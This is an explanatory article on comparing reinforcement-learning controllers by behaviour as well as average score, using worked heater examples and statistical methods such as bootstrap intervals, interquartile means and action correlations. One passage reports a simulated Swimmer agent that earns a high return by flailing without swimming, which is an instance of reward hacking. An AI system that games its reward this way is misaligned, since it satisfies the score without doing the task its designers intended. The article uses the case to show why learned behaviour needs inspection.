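# Comparing Reinforcement-Learning Controllers by Behaviour Instead of Average Score

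## Controllers, rewards and average scores

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to act by trial and error. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that scores what just happened. Training adjusts the agent to collect as much reward as possible. Engineers use this method to produce controllers for buildings, robots and fluid flows, and usually judge a finished controller by its average score over many trials. However, controllers with the same average score can behave quite differently, and training with different rewards can produce almost identical behaviour. Researchers have several other ways to compare controllers, but they disagree about which of them captures a real difference.

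### A room heater as the running example

An electric heater in a single room, for example, might read the room temperature, the outdoor temperature and the time of day once an hour. These readings make up the *state*. The heater then picks an *action*, its power for the next hour, from 0 (off) to 1 (full). The rule that turns states into actions is the *policy*, also called the *controller*. In current work the policy is usually a neural network. It may be deterministic, with one action for each state, or stochastic, with a probability distribution over the possible actions.

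The *reward function* is the formula that gives the heater a number after each hour:

reward = −(discomfort + w × energy used)

Suppose discomfort is one point for every 5 °C the room is below 20 °C, and an hour at full power uses one unit of energy. The designer chooses the weight w, which sets how much energy use counts relative to discomfort. With w = 0.1, an hour at 15 °C on half power earns a reward of −(1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = −1.05. Both terms are penalties, so the highest possible reward is zero.

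Real heating controllers follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Sinergym* (Campoy-Nieves, Manjavacas and colleagues, 2024) describes a software testbed that connects learning agents to a building simulator. Its default reward is minus a weighted sum of power use and degrees outside a comfort range. *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Efficient HVAC Control in Multi-Zone Residential Buildings* (Ziadi, Rochd and colleagues, 2026) uses that testbed to simulate eight houses at a research site in Morocco. The state contains 84 numbers, including the weather and each zone's temperature and occupancy. The action is a set of 16 thermostat settings, a heating and a cooling target for each zone. The controller chooses new settings every ten minutes, or 52,560 times in a simulated year.

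The *return* is the total reward from one such sequence of decisions. Many algorithms discount it, so that later rewards count for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Ziadi and colleagues set it to 0.99. With ten-minute steps, a penalty eleven and a half hours away then counts about half as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible random outcomes.

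A *rollout* is one execution of a trained controller from the start to the end of an episode, which for the heater might be one day. A *training run* is the whole process that produced the controller. It also depends on chance, including the network's initial weights, the actions the agent happens to try, and the order in which it receives its data. A *random seed* is the number that starts the computer's random-number generator and so determines these random choices. If a designer retrains the heater's controller with a new seed and changes nothing else, the resulting controller will be somewhat different.

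Variation between rollouts is easily confused with variation between training runs. *An experimental evaluation of Deep Reinforcement Learning algorithms for HVAC control* (2024) compares learned controllers for an office building and a data centre. Each controller trained for twenty simulated years and was then tested for twenty more. The test results barely changed from year to year, which the paper takes as confirmation that random factors did not significantly affect the agents' results. But every experiment used the same seed, 42. Each controller's twenty test years are therefore rollouts from a single training run, and they don't show how a controller from a second run would have performed.

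### What an average hides

Suppose two heaters, A and B, each run for four winter days. For simplicity, energy is free (w = 0) and there is no discounting. Heater A returns −10 every day, and heater B returns −2, −2, −2 and −34, so both average −10. Heater A constantly underheats the room slightly, while heater B does well for three days and then lets the room freeze on the fourth night.

Counting hours makes the difference clear. Suppose a controller loses one point for each chilly hour, at 15 °C, and four for each freezing hour, at 0 °C.

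| | Comfortable hours | Chilly hours | Freezing hours | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater A | 56 (58%) | 40 (42%) | 0 | −40 |
| Heater B | 80 (83%) | 8 (8%) | 8 (8%) | −40 |

The percentages are a simple version of the *occupancy measure*, the share of time that a controller spends in each state or in each pair of state and action. The discounted version weights early visits more heavily:

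ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) × Σ γᵗ × P(state s and action a at step t)

The sum runs over all steps t, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. To get the expected return, each share is multiplied by the reward for that state and action, and the total is divided by (1 − γ). *AutoQD* (2025) explains that, under standard assumptions, each policy that looks only at the current, fully observed state corresponds to exactly one occupancy measure. The shares give no information about states a controller never enters. If the four days had been mild, heater B's table would not have shown what the heater does on a very cold night.

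This arithmetic also explains why controllers so often have the same average score. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes how, in problems with finitely many states and actions, the possible occupancy measures form a convex polytope, a solid shape with flat faces. Expected return is a weighted sum of a measure's coordinates, so all the measures with a given return lie on a flat slice through the polytope. Except at the highest and lowest returns, that slice usually contains infinitely many different ways of behaving.

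Controllers with the same average return can also have different distributions of returns. Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023) point out in *Beyond Expected Return* that infinitely many distributions share one mean. They imagine a breakfast robot that cooks superbly on 85% of mornings and burns the eggs on the other 15%, and another that cooks a plainer breakfast every day. The two have the same expected return, but they argue that most users would want the second. With heaters, the preference depends on the room. A family would choose A. The owner of a shed with nothing in it to freeze might not care about B's bad night, though in that case the reward function was a poor description of what the owner wanted.

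Flageat and colleagues propose still comparing returns, but subtracting a penalty for their spread, which separates A from B. The penalty misses differences in behaviour that don't affect the returns. For example, they describe a robot that takes a different path each morning to fetch its ingredients but always finishes the job. Its returns hardly vary, so the penalty is small, but a person who shares the kitchen has reason to object to its unpredictable movements.

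An average can describe an outcome that never happens, as with heater B, which did not return −10 on any day. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (2026) gives a starker example, a betting game in which each round raises the player's holdings by 50% or cuts them by 40% with equal chance. The average gain is 5% a round. A player who starts with 100 and stakes everything twice ends with 225, 90, 90 or 36. The mean of these is 110.25, but only one of the four outcomes leaves the player ahead, and with more rounds the most likely result shrinks towards zero. Agents that learned the game with a standard algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), chose stakes less ruinous than betting everything but still finished with less than they started with.

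Besides averaging over days and rounds, a score merges the separate terms of the reward. For the Moroccan houses, Ziadi and colleagues trained one controller with PPO and another with a second common algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), on a reward of the same form. The SAC controller used 6,034 kWh in the simulated year and the PPO controller 8,126 kWh. At least one zone was outside the comfort range of 20 to 26 °C in 37.8% of time steps under SAC, against 15.4% under PPO. A single total would conceal that SAC used less energy while PPO kept people more comfortable. The two controllers must even tie at some weighting of energy against comfort, because PPO wins if only comfort counts, SAC wins if only energy counts, and the totals change smoothly in between.

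In the same study, averaging over rooms hides how uncomfortable one of them was. Ziadi and colleagues measured discomfort in degree-hours, the number of degrees outside the range multiplied by the time spent there. Under SAC, the median zone accumulated 4,513 degree-hours in the year (615 under PPO), while zone 6, which is small and crowded, accumulated 10,713, more than twice the median.

### Different rewards, the same behaviour

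Controllers with different rewards can also behave identically. Suppose two more heaters, C and D, have w = 0.1 and w = 0.5, so D's reward penalises energy use five times as heavily. Suppose also that an hour of full power keeps the room 5 °C warmer during that hour than it would otherwise be. Whenever the unheated room would be at least 5 °C too cold, full power removes one point of discomfort and adds an energy penalty of w, so it raises the reward for any w below 1. Both heaters therefore run at full power whenever it is this cold, and an observer could not tell them apart on a hard winter night.

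Their scores would still make the two heaters look different. If the night has ten cold hours and six points of discomfort remain despite the heating, heater C's own reward function gives −(6 + 0.1 × 10) = −7, and heater D's gives −(6 + 0.5 × 10) = −11. The gap comes entirely from the different values of w, 0.1 for C and 0.5 for D, so the heaters tie when both are scored with the same w.

The difference in w affects behaviour only when the decision is close. On a mild afternoon before a cold evening, an hour of preheating might keep the room one degree warmer for an hour later, which saves 0.2 points. Heater C loses only 0.1 points by preheating, so it preheats, while heater D would lose 0.5, so it waits. In a test period without such afternoons, the two would seem to have learned the same thing.

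Something similar happened in the office building. The 2024 evaluation varied how the reward was split between comfort and power use. In the hot climate, controllers with comfort weights of 95%, 97% and 99% violated the comfort limits by amounts that differed only in the second decimal place. Ignoring the constants that scale each quantity, those weights correspond to values of about 0.053, 0.031 and 0.010 for the heater's w. The weight on energy relative to comfort therefore fell by a factor of about five, but comfort hardly changed. The paper's explanation is that the controllers had reached a physical limit they could not overcome. This evidence is weaker than that from the imaginary heaters because the comparison covers only comfort results, so the controllers may have chosen different settings hour by hour.

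### Four things to compare

Visús, García and Fernández (2021), in *A Taxonomy of Similarity Metrics for Markov Decision Processes*, classified ways to measure how similar two decision problems are. Some measures compare parts of the problems, such as their states or rewards, while others compare the results of learning, either the policies or the performance. They were interested in whether an agent could reuse on one task what it had learned on another, but a similar division applies to controllers, which can be compared by their scores, their actions, the states they reach, or the reward functions behind them.

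Advocates of comparing scores argue that the reward function expresses what the designer wants, so the controller with better returns, measured with adequate statistics, is the better controller regardless of how it achieves them. Heaters A and B have the same mean return, but a statistic that is sensitive to bad days distinguishes them.

Those who compare *actions* hold that a controller is a rule for acting, so two controllers are alike to the extent that they choose similar actions in the situations they will meet. Hussing, d'Aliberti and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Consistent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, make agreement between training runs a goal of training alongside high return, because runs with similar final returns can still differ in their robustness and in how they fail. One way to compare two controllers is to correlate their actions over matched rollouts. Another is to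 give both the same states, as *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026) does for controllers that steady the flow around a cylinder.

The argument for comparing *states* is that a controller matters because of what it brings about. In *On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models*, Yu (2026) considers equal scores under one benchmark reward too weak a test and compares the full distribution of trajectories, the complete records of what a controller observes and does. If two controllers have the same distribution, no score computed from their trajectories can distinguish them. Heaters A and B fail this test because their trajectories differ during the eight freezing hours.

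Advocates of comparing *reward functions* argue that agents with different aims can behave alike in one environment and differently in another. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (2020) gives a small example with two reward functions on a grid of nine squares. The same routes are best under both when every step goes where the agent intends, but different routes are best when the floor is slippery. The paper also shows two reward functions that look different but are equivalent, so reading the formulas side by side is no substitute for a proper measure. Comparing rewards would not find anything wrong with heater B if A and B learned from the same reward with different seeds, but it can tell C from D in the middle of winter, before the first mild afternoon.

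## The case for comparing scores, with better statistics

Someone who favours comparing scores can accept everything above about heaters A and B and still see no reason to look at behaviour. Heater B's returns were −2, −2, −2 and −34, which clearly show the bad night, and only averaging them hid it. On this view, engineers should keep comparing returns and take more care with the statistics.

The reward function expresses what the designer wants, so it also determines which differences in behaviour to ignore. Suppose two delivery robots reach the same doors at the same times, but one passes a pillar on the left and the other on the right. Their steering commands at that moment are opposite, so a comparison of actions would show a large difference, though no customer would notice it. Anyone who compares behaviour has to decide which differences matter, and the designer already made that decision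 when writing the reward.

Scores can also compare controllers that take different kinds of action. One heater might choose a power between 0 and 1, another might only switch on or off, and a third might set a target temperature for a built-in thermostat. There is no direct way to compare a power of 0.4 with a target of 19 °C. But all three heaters use energy and affect comfort, so one reward function can score them all.

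### Differences that come from chance

Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how badly a handful of training runs can mislead. They trained a simulated running robot, HalfCheetah, ten times with the same algorithm and settings, changing only the random seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The averages were so far apart that a standard significance test gave p = 0.0016, below the usual threshold of 0.05. (A p-value is the probability of a gap at least this large if only chance separated the groups.) Someone who saw the two learning curves under different names would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

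One such split might be a fluke, so Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, measured how often it happens. They repeatedly drew two random groups from 42 training runs of a single algorithm and counted how often the difference between them was statistically significant. At the usual threshold, this should happen 5% of the time. With five runs per group, it happened slightly more often than that under Welch's t-test, which compares two means without assuming equal spread, and about 10% of the time under a bootstrap test.

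The bootstrap test redraws each group's scores at random, allowing repeats, and records the difference between the two means. After thousands of redraws, it finds the range that holds the middle 95% of these differences and counts the difference as real if that range excludes zero. Five scores poorly represent all the scores that training could have produced, so the range tends to be too narrow.

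Small groups also hide differences that are real. In *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Statistical Comparisons of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the same three researchers simulated two algorithms whose true means differed by one standard deviation of the variation between runs. Welch's test detected the difference 27% of the time with five runs each and 86% of the time with twenty. The number of runs needed in each group is roughly

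n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ / Δ)²

where σ is the standard deviation between runs and Δ is the true difference. The 1.96 corresponds to the 5% threshold and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detection. Halving the difference quadruples the number of runs. *What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning as a late stage of model training, does this sum for a measured σ of 5 percentage points. A gain of 5 points needs 16 runs per group, a gain of 3 needs 44 and a gain of 2 needs 99. The guide remarks that almost nobody runs a hundred seeds, and that most of its own two-point gains were not defensible either.

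### The spread within one controller

More training runs do not help if each controller's own score is a bad summary. In *Let's Play Again*, Clary, Foley and colleagues (2019) trained agents on five Atari games, with ten seeds for each combination of game and algorithm, and had each trained agent play its game 100 times. On Q*bert, the scores of agents trained with A2C, a common algorithm, formed two clusters. The mean score, about 2,425, fell between the clusters, and hardly any games ended with a score near it.

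On Space Invaders, two clusters appeared only when the researchers pooled the ten agents, so the split was between training runs. On Q*bert, the split was within individual agents. When the split is between runs, it makes sense for an engineer to train several controllers and keep a good one, but when every controller is erratic, choosing among them achieves little.

If an engineer trains ten heater controllers and installs the one with the highest average score, part of that score is probably good luck. Clary and colleagues suggest scoring the chosen controller again on fresh episodes, and more generally reporting the whole distribution of scores. Running a trained controller on extra episodes takes far less computing than training a new one.

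### The interquartile mean

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) responded to such criticisms with a set of tools that many researchers now use. The best known is the *interquartile mean*, which drops the lowest and highest quarters of the scores and averages the rest.

Suppose an engineer trains a heater with eight seeds and gets these average returns:

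−40, −13, −12, −9, −8, −7, −4, −3

The ordinary mean is −12, although five of the eight runs scored higher. The interquartile mean drops the two lowest and two highest scores and averages the remaining four (−12, −9, −8 and −7), which gives −9. If the worst run had scored −80, the ordinary mean would fall to −17 and the interquartile mean would stay the same. The median, −8.5, would not change either, but it uses only the two middle scores, so it usually varies more from one set of runs to the next.

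Agarwal and colleagues put a bootstrap interval around this number. When there are several tasks, they resample the runs separately within each task, which is called a *stratified* bootstrap. Five runs on each of 26 games give 130 scores, a much better basis for an overall interval than five runs on one game. They also recommend reporting the probability of improvement, the chance that a random run of one algorithm beats a random run of the other. Studies commonly used three to ten runs, but reliable medians needed 50 to 100 on Atari 100k, a benchmark that allows only a short period of training on each game. Many published improvements on this benchmark had only a 50–70% probability of improvement, where 50% means that each algorithm is equally likely to score higher.

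The interquartile mean is useful for measuring how a training method typically performs, but it is a poor way to judge a single controller over many days. Heater B's four daily returns have an interquartile mean of −2, because the calculation discards the freezing night and one of the good days. Heater A's is −10, so B would look far better.

### Policy reproducibility

Flageat and colleagues worked on this second problem. They define *policy reproducibility* as the spread of returns when one fixed policy runs many times. Sources of this variation include different starting positions, noisy sensors and imperfect motors.

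Their measure of spread is the median absolute deviation (MAD). It takes the distance of each return from the median return, and then the median of those distances:

MAD = median(|Rᵢ − median(R)|)

Their penalty for spread is a multiple of the MAD, and the score that remains is the lower confidence bound:

LCB = mean return − α × MAD

The user chooses α. At zero the formula gives the ordinary mean, and larger values favour consistent policies.

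One of their experiments used Ant, a simulated four-legged robot, with random starting positions. They trained ten policies with each algorithm and ran every policy 256 times. Soft actor-critic had a mean return of 7,269. Evolution strategies, a method that makes random changes to a network's weights and moves towards those that raise the total reward, had a mean return of 5,306. With the penalty for spread, evolution strategies scored higher, with 4,627 against 3,646 for soft actor-critic.

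However, the reversal depended on an α of 2,000. Soft actor-critic's MAD was only 1.7 points, on returns of more than 7,000, and evolution strategies' was 0.3. Evolution strategies therefore score higher only when α exceeds about 1,400, and few users would give up nearly 2,000 points of return to remove one or two points of variation. The penalty is easier to justify when the motors are noisy. Soft actor-critic's MAD then rose to 119 while that of evolution strategies stayed below 1, so an α of about 20 is enough to reverse the order.

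The MAD was chosen because a few outlying rollouts barely affect it, but this also makes it insensitive to rare disasters. The table applies the measures to the two heaters.

| | Mean | Interquartile mean | MAD | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heater A | −10 | −10 | 0 | 0 |
| Heater B | −10 | −2 | 0 | 13.9 |

Three of B's four returns equal its median, so its MAD is zero however cold the fourth night gets. A penalty for spread therefore separates the two heaters only if it uses a measure that responds to rare events, such as the standard deviation, which Flageat and colleagues also try. Every column uses the same data, and whoever chooses the statistic still has to decide how much a bad night matters.

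### What researchers report now

Several papers from 2025 and 2026 follow the standard practice of summarising scores with the interquartile mean and a bootstrap interval, but the number of training runs varies widely. *CIG* (2026), on how agents explore, uses five runs and describes this form of reporting as the "community accepted way" to get significant results. *XQCfD* (2026), on speeding up training with existing data, uses ten. Its intervals cover 80%, from the 10th to the 90th percentile, so they are narrower than the more usual 95% intervals would be.

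The amount of computation required helps to explain the small numbers of seeds. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) began with three seeds and later increased to nine, so its interquartile mean averages the middle five. In all but one environment, the researchers had to train for fewer iterations to run all nine. *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), by contrast, uses 50 seeds. Every variant of its method starts from the same 50 random states, and the paper averages the differences between matching runs.

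A score also depends on when in training the researcher takes it. In that study, some agents' returns still varied by 5 to 21 points between the last checkpoints, so the researchers averaged over several checkpoints. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) averages over the last tenth of training for the same reason. It then bootstraps the difference between two methods directly, which is more reliable than checking by eye whether two intervals overlap.

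Other papers keep the ordinary mean. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) reports the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n and explains that this interval measures uncertainty about the mean, while the standard deviation measures how much runs differ. More runs shrink the interval but leave the standard deviation roughly unchanged. The multiplier 1.96 is accurate only for large samples. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook treatment that calls a result from one seed "an anecdote", uses a multiplier that depends on the number of runs. For five runs it is 2.78, so an interval based on 1.96 would be about 30% too narrow.

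Researchers still disagree about how many runs a bootstrap interval needs. Colas and colleagues advised in 2019 against using the bootstrap test with fewer than 50 runs per algorithm. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found about 20 sufficient in an example where a few runs went very badly. Pooling many tasks makes fewer runs more defensible for an overall score, but it doesn't justify a claim about a single task based on five seeds.

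### Equal returns, earned differently

Even with unlimited runs and rollouts, we cannot tell from a controller's returns how it behaved. Suppose heater E has the same four daily returns as heater B, but on the fourth day it lets the room freeze at midday instead of at night. The reward does not depend on the time of day, so every statistic in the table is identical for the two heaters, even though someone who works in the room would notice the difference.

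Henderson and colleagues found a real example in Swimmer, a simulated snake-like robot meant to propel itself through a fluid. An agent can curl up and flail without swimming properly and still collect a return of about 130, so the learning curve rises as if training had worked. The researchers saw the problem in video replays, and they ask authors to show the learned behaviour as well as the returns.

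Flageat and colleagues also measured how much a policy's behaviour varied between rollouts, using features such as how long each of a robot's feet touches the ground. On Ant, the algorithms compared much as they had on returns, but on other tasks evolution strategies were less consistent by this measure.

A supporter of scores can reply that these are faults in the reward function. If midday matters more than midnight, the designer should give it more weight, and if flailing should not count as swimming, the reward function should not reward it. This is a good answer once somebody has noticed the problem, but the designer has to know about a difference before writing a term for it. Heaters B and E have identical returns, so comparing their scores would not show how they differ.

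## Correlating the actions of two controllers over a rollout

Heaters B and E have the same four daily returns, but their actions are easy to tell apart. Suppose that on the fourth day each heater switches off for its eight freezing hours and runs at full power the rest of the time. B is then off at night and E around midday. Pearson's correlation coefficient, r, is a common way to compare two such series. It is 1 when the series rise and fall together in an exact straight-line relationship, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when the relationship is exact but one falls as the other rises. For B and E on the fourth day, r is −0.5.

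### The procedure

The engineer starts both controllers in the same state and exposes them to the same disturbances. For the heaters, that means the same room temperature at midnight and the same weather. The engineer records the action at every step and computes

r = Σ(aₜ − ā)(bₜ − b̄) / √(Σ(aₜ − ā)² × Σ(bₜ − b̄)²)

where aₜ and bₜ are the two controllers' actions at step t, and ā and b̄ are their averages over the rollout. B and E each average two thirds of full power. They are both on for eight hours, which adds 8 × (1/3 × 1/3) = 8/9 to the top of the fraction. In the other sixteen hours only one of them is on, which adds 16 × (1/3 × −2/3) = −32/9. The total is −24/9, the bottom of the fraction is 48/9, and the ratio is −0.5.

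Comparing two controllers with several actions gives one correlation per action. The controllers for the Moroccan houses choose 16 thermostat settings, so each pair has 16 correlations. These are worth looking at separately, because their average could hide one setting that the controllers move in opposite directions.

The engineer then repeats the comparison on other days and averages the results. If B and E behaved identically on the three good days, their daily correlations would be 1, 1, 1 and −0.5, with a mean of about 0.63. This mean doesn't describe any single day, as with heater B's average return, so the engineer should report the lowest correlation beside it.

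Joining all the days into one long series could produce a high correlation even if the two heaters disagreed about every hour within each day, because both use more power on cold days than on mild ones. It can also make the p-value too small. The usual significance test for r treats each step as independent, but a heater's power at 3 pm is normally close to its power at 2 pm. Counting each rollout as one observation and bootstrapping over rollouts is safer.

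### Grouping many controllers

With more than two controllers, the engineer can put the correlations for every pair in a matrix. Suppose C1 and C2 are heaters from two training runs with an energy weight of 0.1, and D1 and D2 come from two runs with a weight of 0.5. Their matrix might look like this:

| | C1 | C2 | D1 | D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | 1 | 0.93 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| C2 | 0.93 | 1 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
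| D1 | 0.61 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.90 |
| D2 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1 |

A simple clustering method joins the most similar pair first, C1 and C2, and then D1 and D2. It joins the two groups last, at their average correlation of 0.61. In this invented example, the method groups the heaters by reward, although it had no information about the rewards. *Reward Learning with Trees* (2022) takes the same step with reward functions. It computes a similarity for every pair and draws a map that places similar functions close together.

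Ten controllers form 45 pairs, but the engineer can fill the matrix by running each controller only once per test day and reusing the recordings. The method also needs no access to the networks. Stork, Zaefferer and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Behavior of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, give this as a reason to study actions. They evolved controllers whose networks differed in structure as well as in weights, which made the internal workings very hard to compare.

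Correlation also ignores units, because multiplying a series by a positive number or adding a constant leaves r unchanged. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* relies on this property to compare rewards. An engineer can likewise correlate one controller's heater power with another's thermostat target to see whether the two controllers call for more heat at the same times.

However, r measures only how close the relationship is to a straight line. *Recurrent Off-policy Baselines for Memory-based Continuous Control* (2021) uses it to compare two networks that estimate future return, on the grounds that both learn from the same target. Controllers trained on different rewards have no common target, so there is less reason to expect a straight line.

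### A copy that is too weak

Suppose heater G always uses half the power of heater F. Over four hours, F's power settings are 0.2, 0.6, 1.0 and 0.6, and G's are 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.3. Their correlation is exactly 1, but G can never supply more than half the heat that F can, so the room will be cold with G on a night when it needs full power.

This follows directly from ignoring units, since a change of scale looks the same as a change of strength. The remedy is to report the size of the gap as well:

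mean absolute difference = (1/T) × Σ |aₜ − bₜ|

where T is the number of steps. For F and G the result is 0.3, which is 30% of the heater's range. This number requires a common unit, so it isn't available when one heater sets a power and the other a temperature. In that case, a high correlation shows only that the controllers respond at the same times.

### A copy that is one step late

Suppose one battery repeatedly charges for an hour (+1), rests for an hour (0), discharges for an hour (−1) and rests for another hour, and a second battery follows the same cycle an hour later. Over whole cycles, one battery is always resting when the other is active, so every product in the formula is zero and r = 0. If the engineer shifts the second series back by an hour, r = 1.

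To find a delay between the two controllers' actions, the engineer computes r between aₜ and bₜ₊ₗ for a range of lags l and looks for the highest value. *MLREF* (2026), a method for building reward functions out of reusable modules, does this with the rewards and performance recorded during training, because a reward may take time to affect performance. It shifts the series in one direction only, but either controller might act first, so the range should also include negative lags.

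The report should give the lag along with the correlation, because a delay can ruin a controller. Suppose electricity costs 10, 20, 30 and 20 cents in successive hours of the battery's cycle. The battery that acts on time buys at 10 and sells at 30, while the one that acts an hour late buys and sells at 20, so it earns nothing. Timing also matters for a controller in *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* that smooths waves in a falling film of liquid. It senses a wave upstream and waits eleven steps before acting, roughly the time the wave takes to arrive. Without the wait, the same commands would act on the wrong part of the film.

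The highest of the scan's forty correlations will often be fairly high by chance, particularly in a short rollout. Repeating series are also ambiguous, because a battery on a four-hour cycle looks the same running one hour late as it does running three hours early.

### One wrong action in a hundred

Suppose a controller balances a pole on a cart by alternating between pushes of +1 and −1 for 100 steps. A second controller takes the same actions except at one step, where it pushes the opposite way. The two agree 99 times and disagree once, so the average product of their actions is (99 − 1)/100 = 0.98. The single change barely affects the means and variances, so the correlation r is also about 0.98. If the pole was about to fall at that step, the second controller fails to keep it up.

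The largest single difference between the two controllers' actions, along with the time it occurred, is more informative than the mean absolute difference. A gap of 2 at one step in a 100-step rollout adds only 0.02 to the mean.

Two controllers in *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (2018) show how much a brief error can matter. They had similar average steering errors when measured against recorded driving, and plots of their steering showed no obvious difference in quality. But one made a large error in a turn. When both drove in a simulator, that controller crashed in every trial, usually because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. The other completed most of its trials.

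Stork and colleagues found something similar in a small maze, where an agent ranked only 13th chose a different action from the best agent on just one of the squares the best agent passed through. A large difference can also be harmless, as it was for the two delivery robots passing a pillar. An engineer can therefore use the largest difference to find where to look in the recording, then check what happened next to see whether it mattered.

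### A shared daily cycle

Many controllers in buildings and energy systems have an obvious daily routine. On a typical day in *RL-ADN* (2024), a testbed for controlling batteries in local electricity networks, the PPO and SAC controllers both charged the battery between 1 am and 5 am, when electricity was cheap. In the afternoon, all the learned controllers charged at low prices and discharged at high ones. In Nweye, Kaspar and colleagues' *CityLearn v2* (2024), a simulator of neighbourhoods with batteries and heat pumps, a SAC controller learned to charge storage in off-peak hours and use it mainly at peak times.

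Such a routine can account for most of a correlation. Suppose that 90% of the variance in each controller's actions comes from the same daily cycle, s, and 10% from independent habits, x and y. With the total variance set to 1,

r = covariance(s + x, s + y) / 1 = variance(s) = 0.9

Any two controllers of this kind have a correlation of 0.9 because both have learned the cycle, which may be most of the job. Once the engineer subtracts the cycle, only x and y remain, and the correlation drops to 0, which shows that the controllers have nothing else in common.

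To remove the cycle, the engineer can subtract the actions of a baseline controller, such as a simple timer, from both series. If the baseline is instead a third learned controller with independent habits, z, the remainders are x − z and y − z. Both contain −z, so their covariance is 0.1 and each has a variance of 0.2. Their correlation is therefore 0.5, even though the original two controllers have no habits in common. A timer avoids this problem because it has no habits to subtract.

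Another option is to predict both controllers' actions from inputs that neither can influence, such as the hour, the price and the weather, and correlate the prediction errors. The engineer should use the same prediction for both controllers, because subtracting a separate prediction from each would remove any difference between their rules that the predictions had captured. *Calibration-First Reward-Component Auditing for Reinforcement Learning Control in Smart Greenhouses* (2026) fitted small decision trees to the actions of controllers trained with two reward designs. On average over six actuators, the trees reproduced 94.5% of the variance under one design and 94.3% under the other, so subtracting each controller's own tree would leave about 6% of the variance.

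Those two percentages are almost equal, but they measure how closely a simple rule can imitate each controller, not how similarly the two controllers act. One controller could open the vents whenever the greenhouse is warm while the other closes them, and a small tree would describe both equally well.

### Actions at their limits

Controllers often spend much of their time at the limits of their range, where the relationship between two controllers' actions is rarely linear. Suppose one controller sets a heater's power to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 1 over five increasingly cold hours, and another sets it to 0, 0.5, 0.8, 0.9 and 1. Both raise the power every hour, but r is only 0.71. Spearman's rank correlation applies the same formula after replacing each value with its rank within its series. Both series have the same order, so their rank correlation is 1.

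Rank correlation has no advantage over ordinary correlation when controllers use only their extreme commands. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning Discovers a Novel Control Algorithm for Mitigating Flow-Induced Vibrations* (2026), a PPO controller learned to calm two vibrating cylinders in a current. Early in training its motor commands covered the whole range from −1 to +1, but by the end both motors switched almost entirely between the two limits. When each series has only two values, Spearman's and Pearson's coefficients are identical, and it is clearer to count how often the controllers choose the same limit.

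That count can be high even when r is close to zero. Suppose two heaters are each on for 95 hours out of 100 and off for five, but never off in the same hour. They agree in 90 of the 100 hours, but r is about −0.05 because their actions vary only through their off hours, which never overlap. The heaters are similar for someone interested in the electricity bill, but the correlation matters more if the worry is both being off at once.

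If a heater's power never changes, its deviations from the mean are all zero, and the formula divides zero by zero. On a hard winter night, heaters C and D both stay at full power, so their correlation is undefined. Software that replaces undefined values with 0 would record them as unrelated.

*WorldFailBench* (2026), which tests whether learned simulators reproduce how controllers fail, has the same problem when it correlates failure rates, and averages only the tasks with a defined correlation. For the heaters, dropping the undefined nights would discard the strongest evidence that they behave alike. An engineer who drops them should report how many rollouts were undefined and their mean absolute difference, which is zero for C and D. Nearly constant series need the same care, because if two heaters stay between 0.99 and 1.00, r reflects only tiny fluctuations.

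### Why feedback complicates the comparison

Matched rollouts begin in the same state but diverge once the two controllers take different actions. Their rooms then have different temperatures, so each controller responds to a different state. A later difference in their actions may come from the controllers' rules, the states or both.

Feedback can make two rules look more alike than they are. Suppose one heater uses 0.2 of full power for every degree the room is below 20 °C, and a weaker heater uses 0.1. At the same room temperature, the weaker heater would always use half as much power. But suppose each heater has its own room, which would be at 14 °C without heating, and full power adds 5 °C. The stronger heater settles at a power of 0.6 and a temperature of 17 °C, and the weaker one at 0.4 and 16 °C. The weaker heater now uses two thirds as much power instead of half, because its room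 is colder.

Feedback can also make rules look less alike than they are. On the mild afternoon described earlier, heater C preheats and heater D waits, so an hour later C's room is one degree warmer. If both then follow the rule of 0.2 per degree, C uses 0.2 less power than D. The recordings then contain two differences in power, although only the first comes from a difference between the rules.

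In a less stable system, the gap may grow until one rollout ends early. Stork and colleagues also trained agents to balance a pendulum on a cart, and the simulation stopped if the cart went too far to either side. Some poor agents lasted only a few steps. The formula for r needs two series of equal length, so comparing such an agent with a good one leaves out nearly all of the good agent's actions. The lengths of the rollouts should therefore be reported with the correlation.

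For reasons like these, some researchers doubt that matching actions step by step is a good measure of behaviour. Fraschini, Tenedini and colleagues (2026), who compress large numbers of policies into a simpler space, call it a "myopic proxy" for similarity. Work on driving supports this doubt. *Addressing the Waypoint-Action Gap in End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Vehicle Motion Models* (2026) compared a model's steering, throttle and braking with recorded targets, then used a model of the car's motion to convert both sets of commands into paths and compared those. Errors in the paths were a better guide to how often the model drove successfully than errors in the commands.

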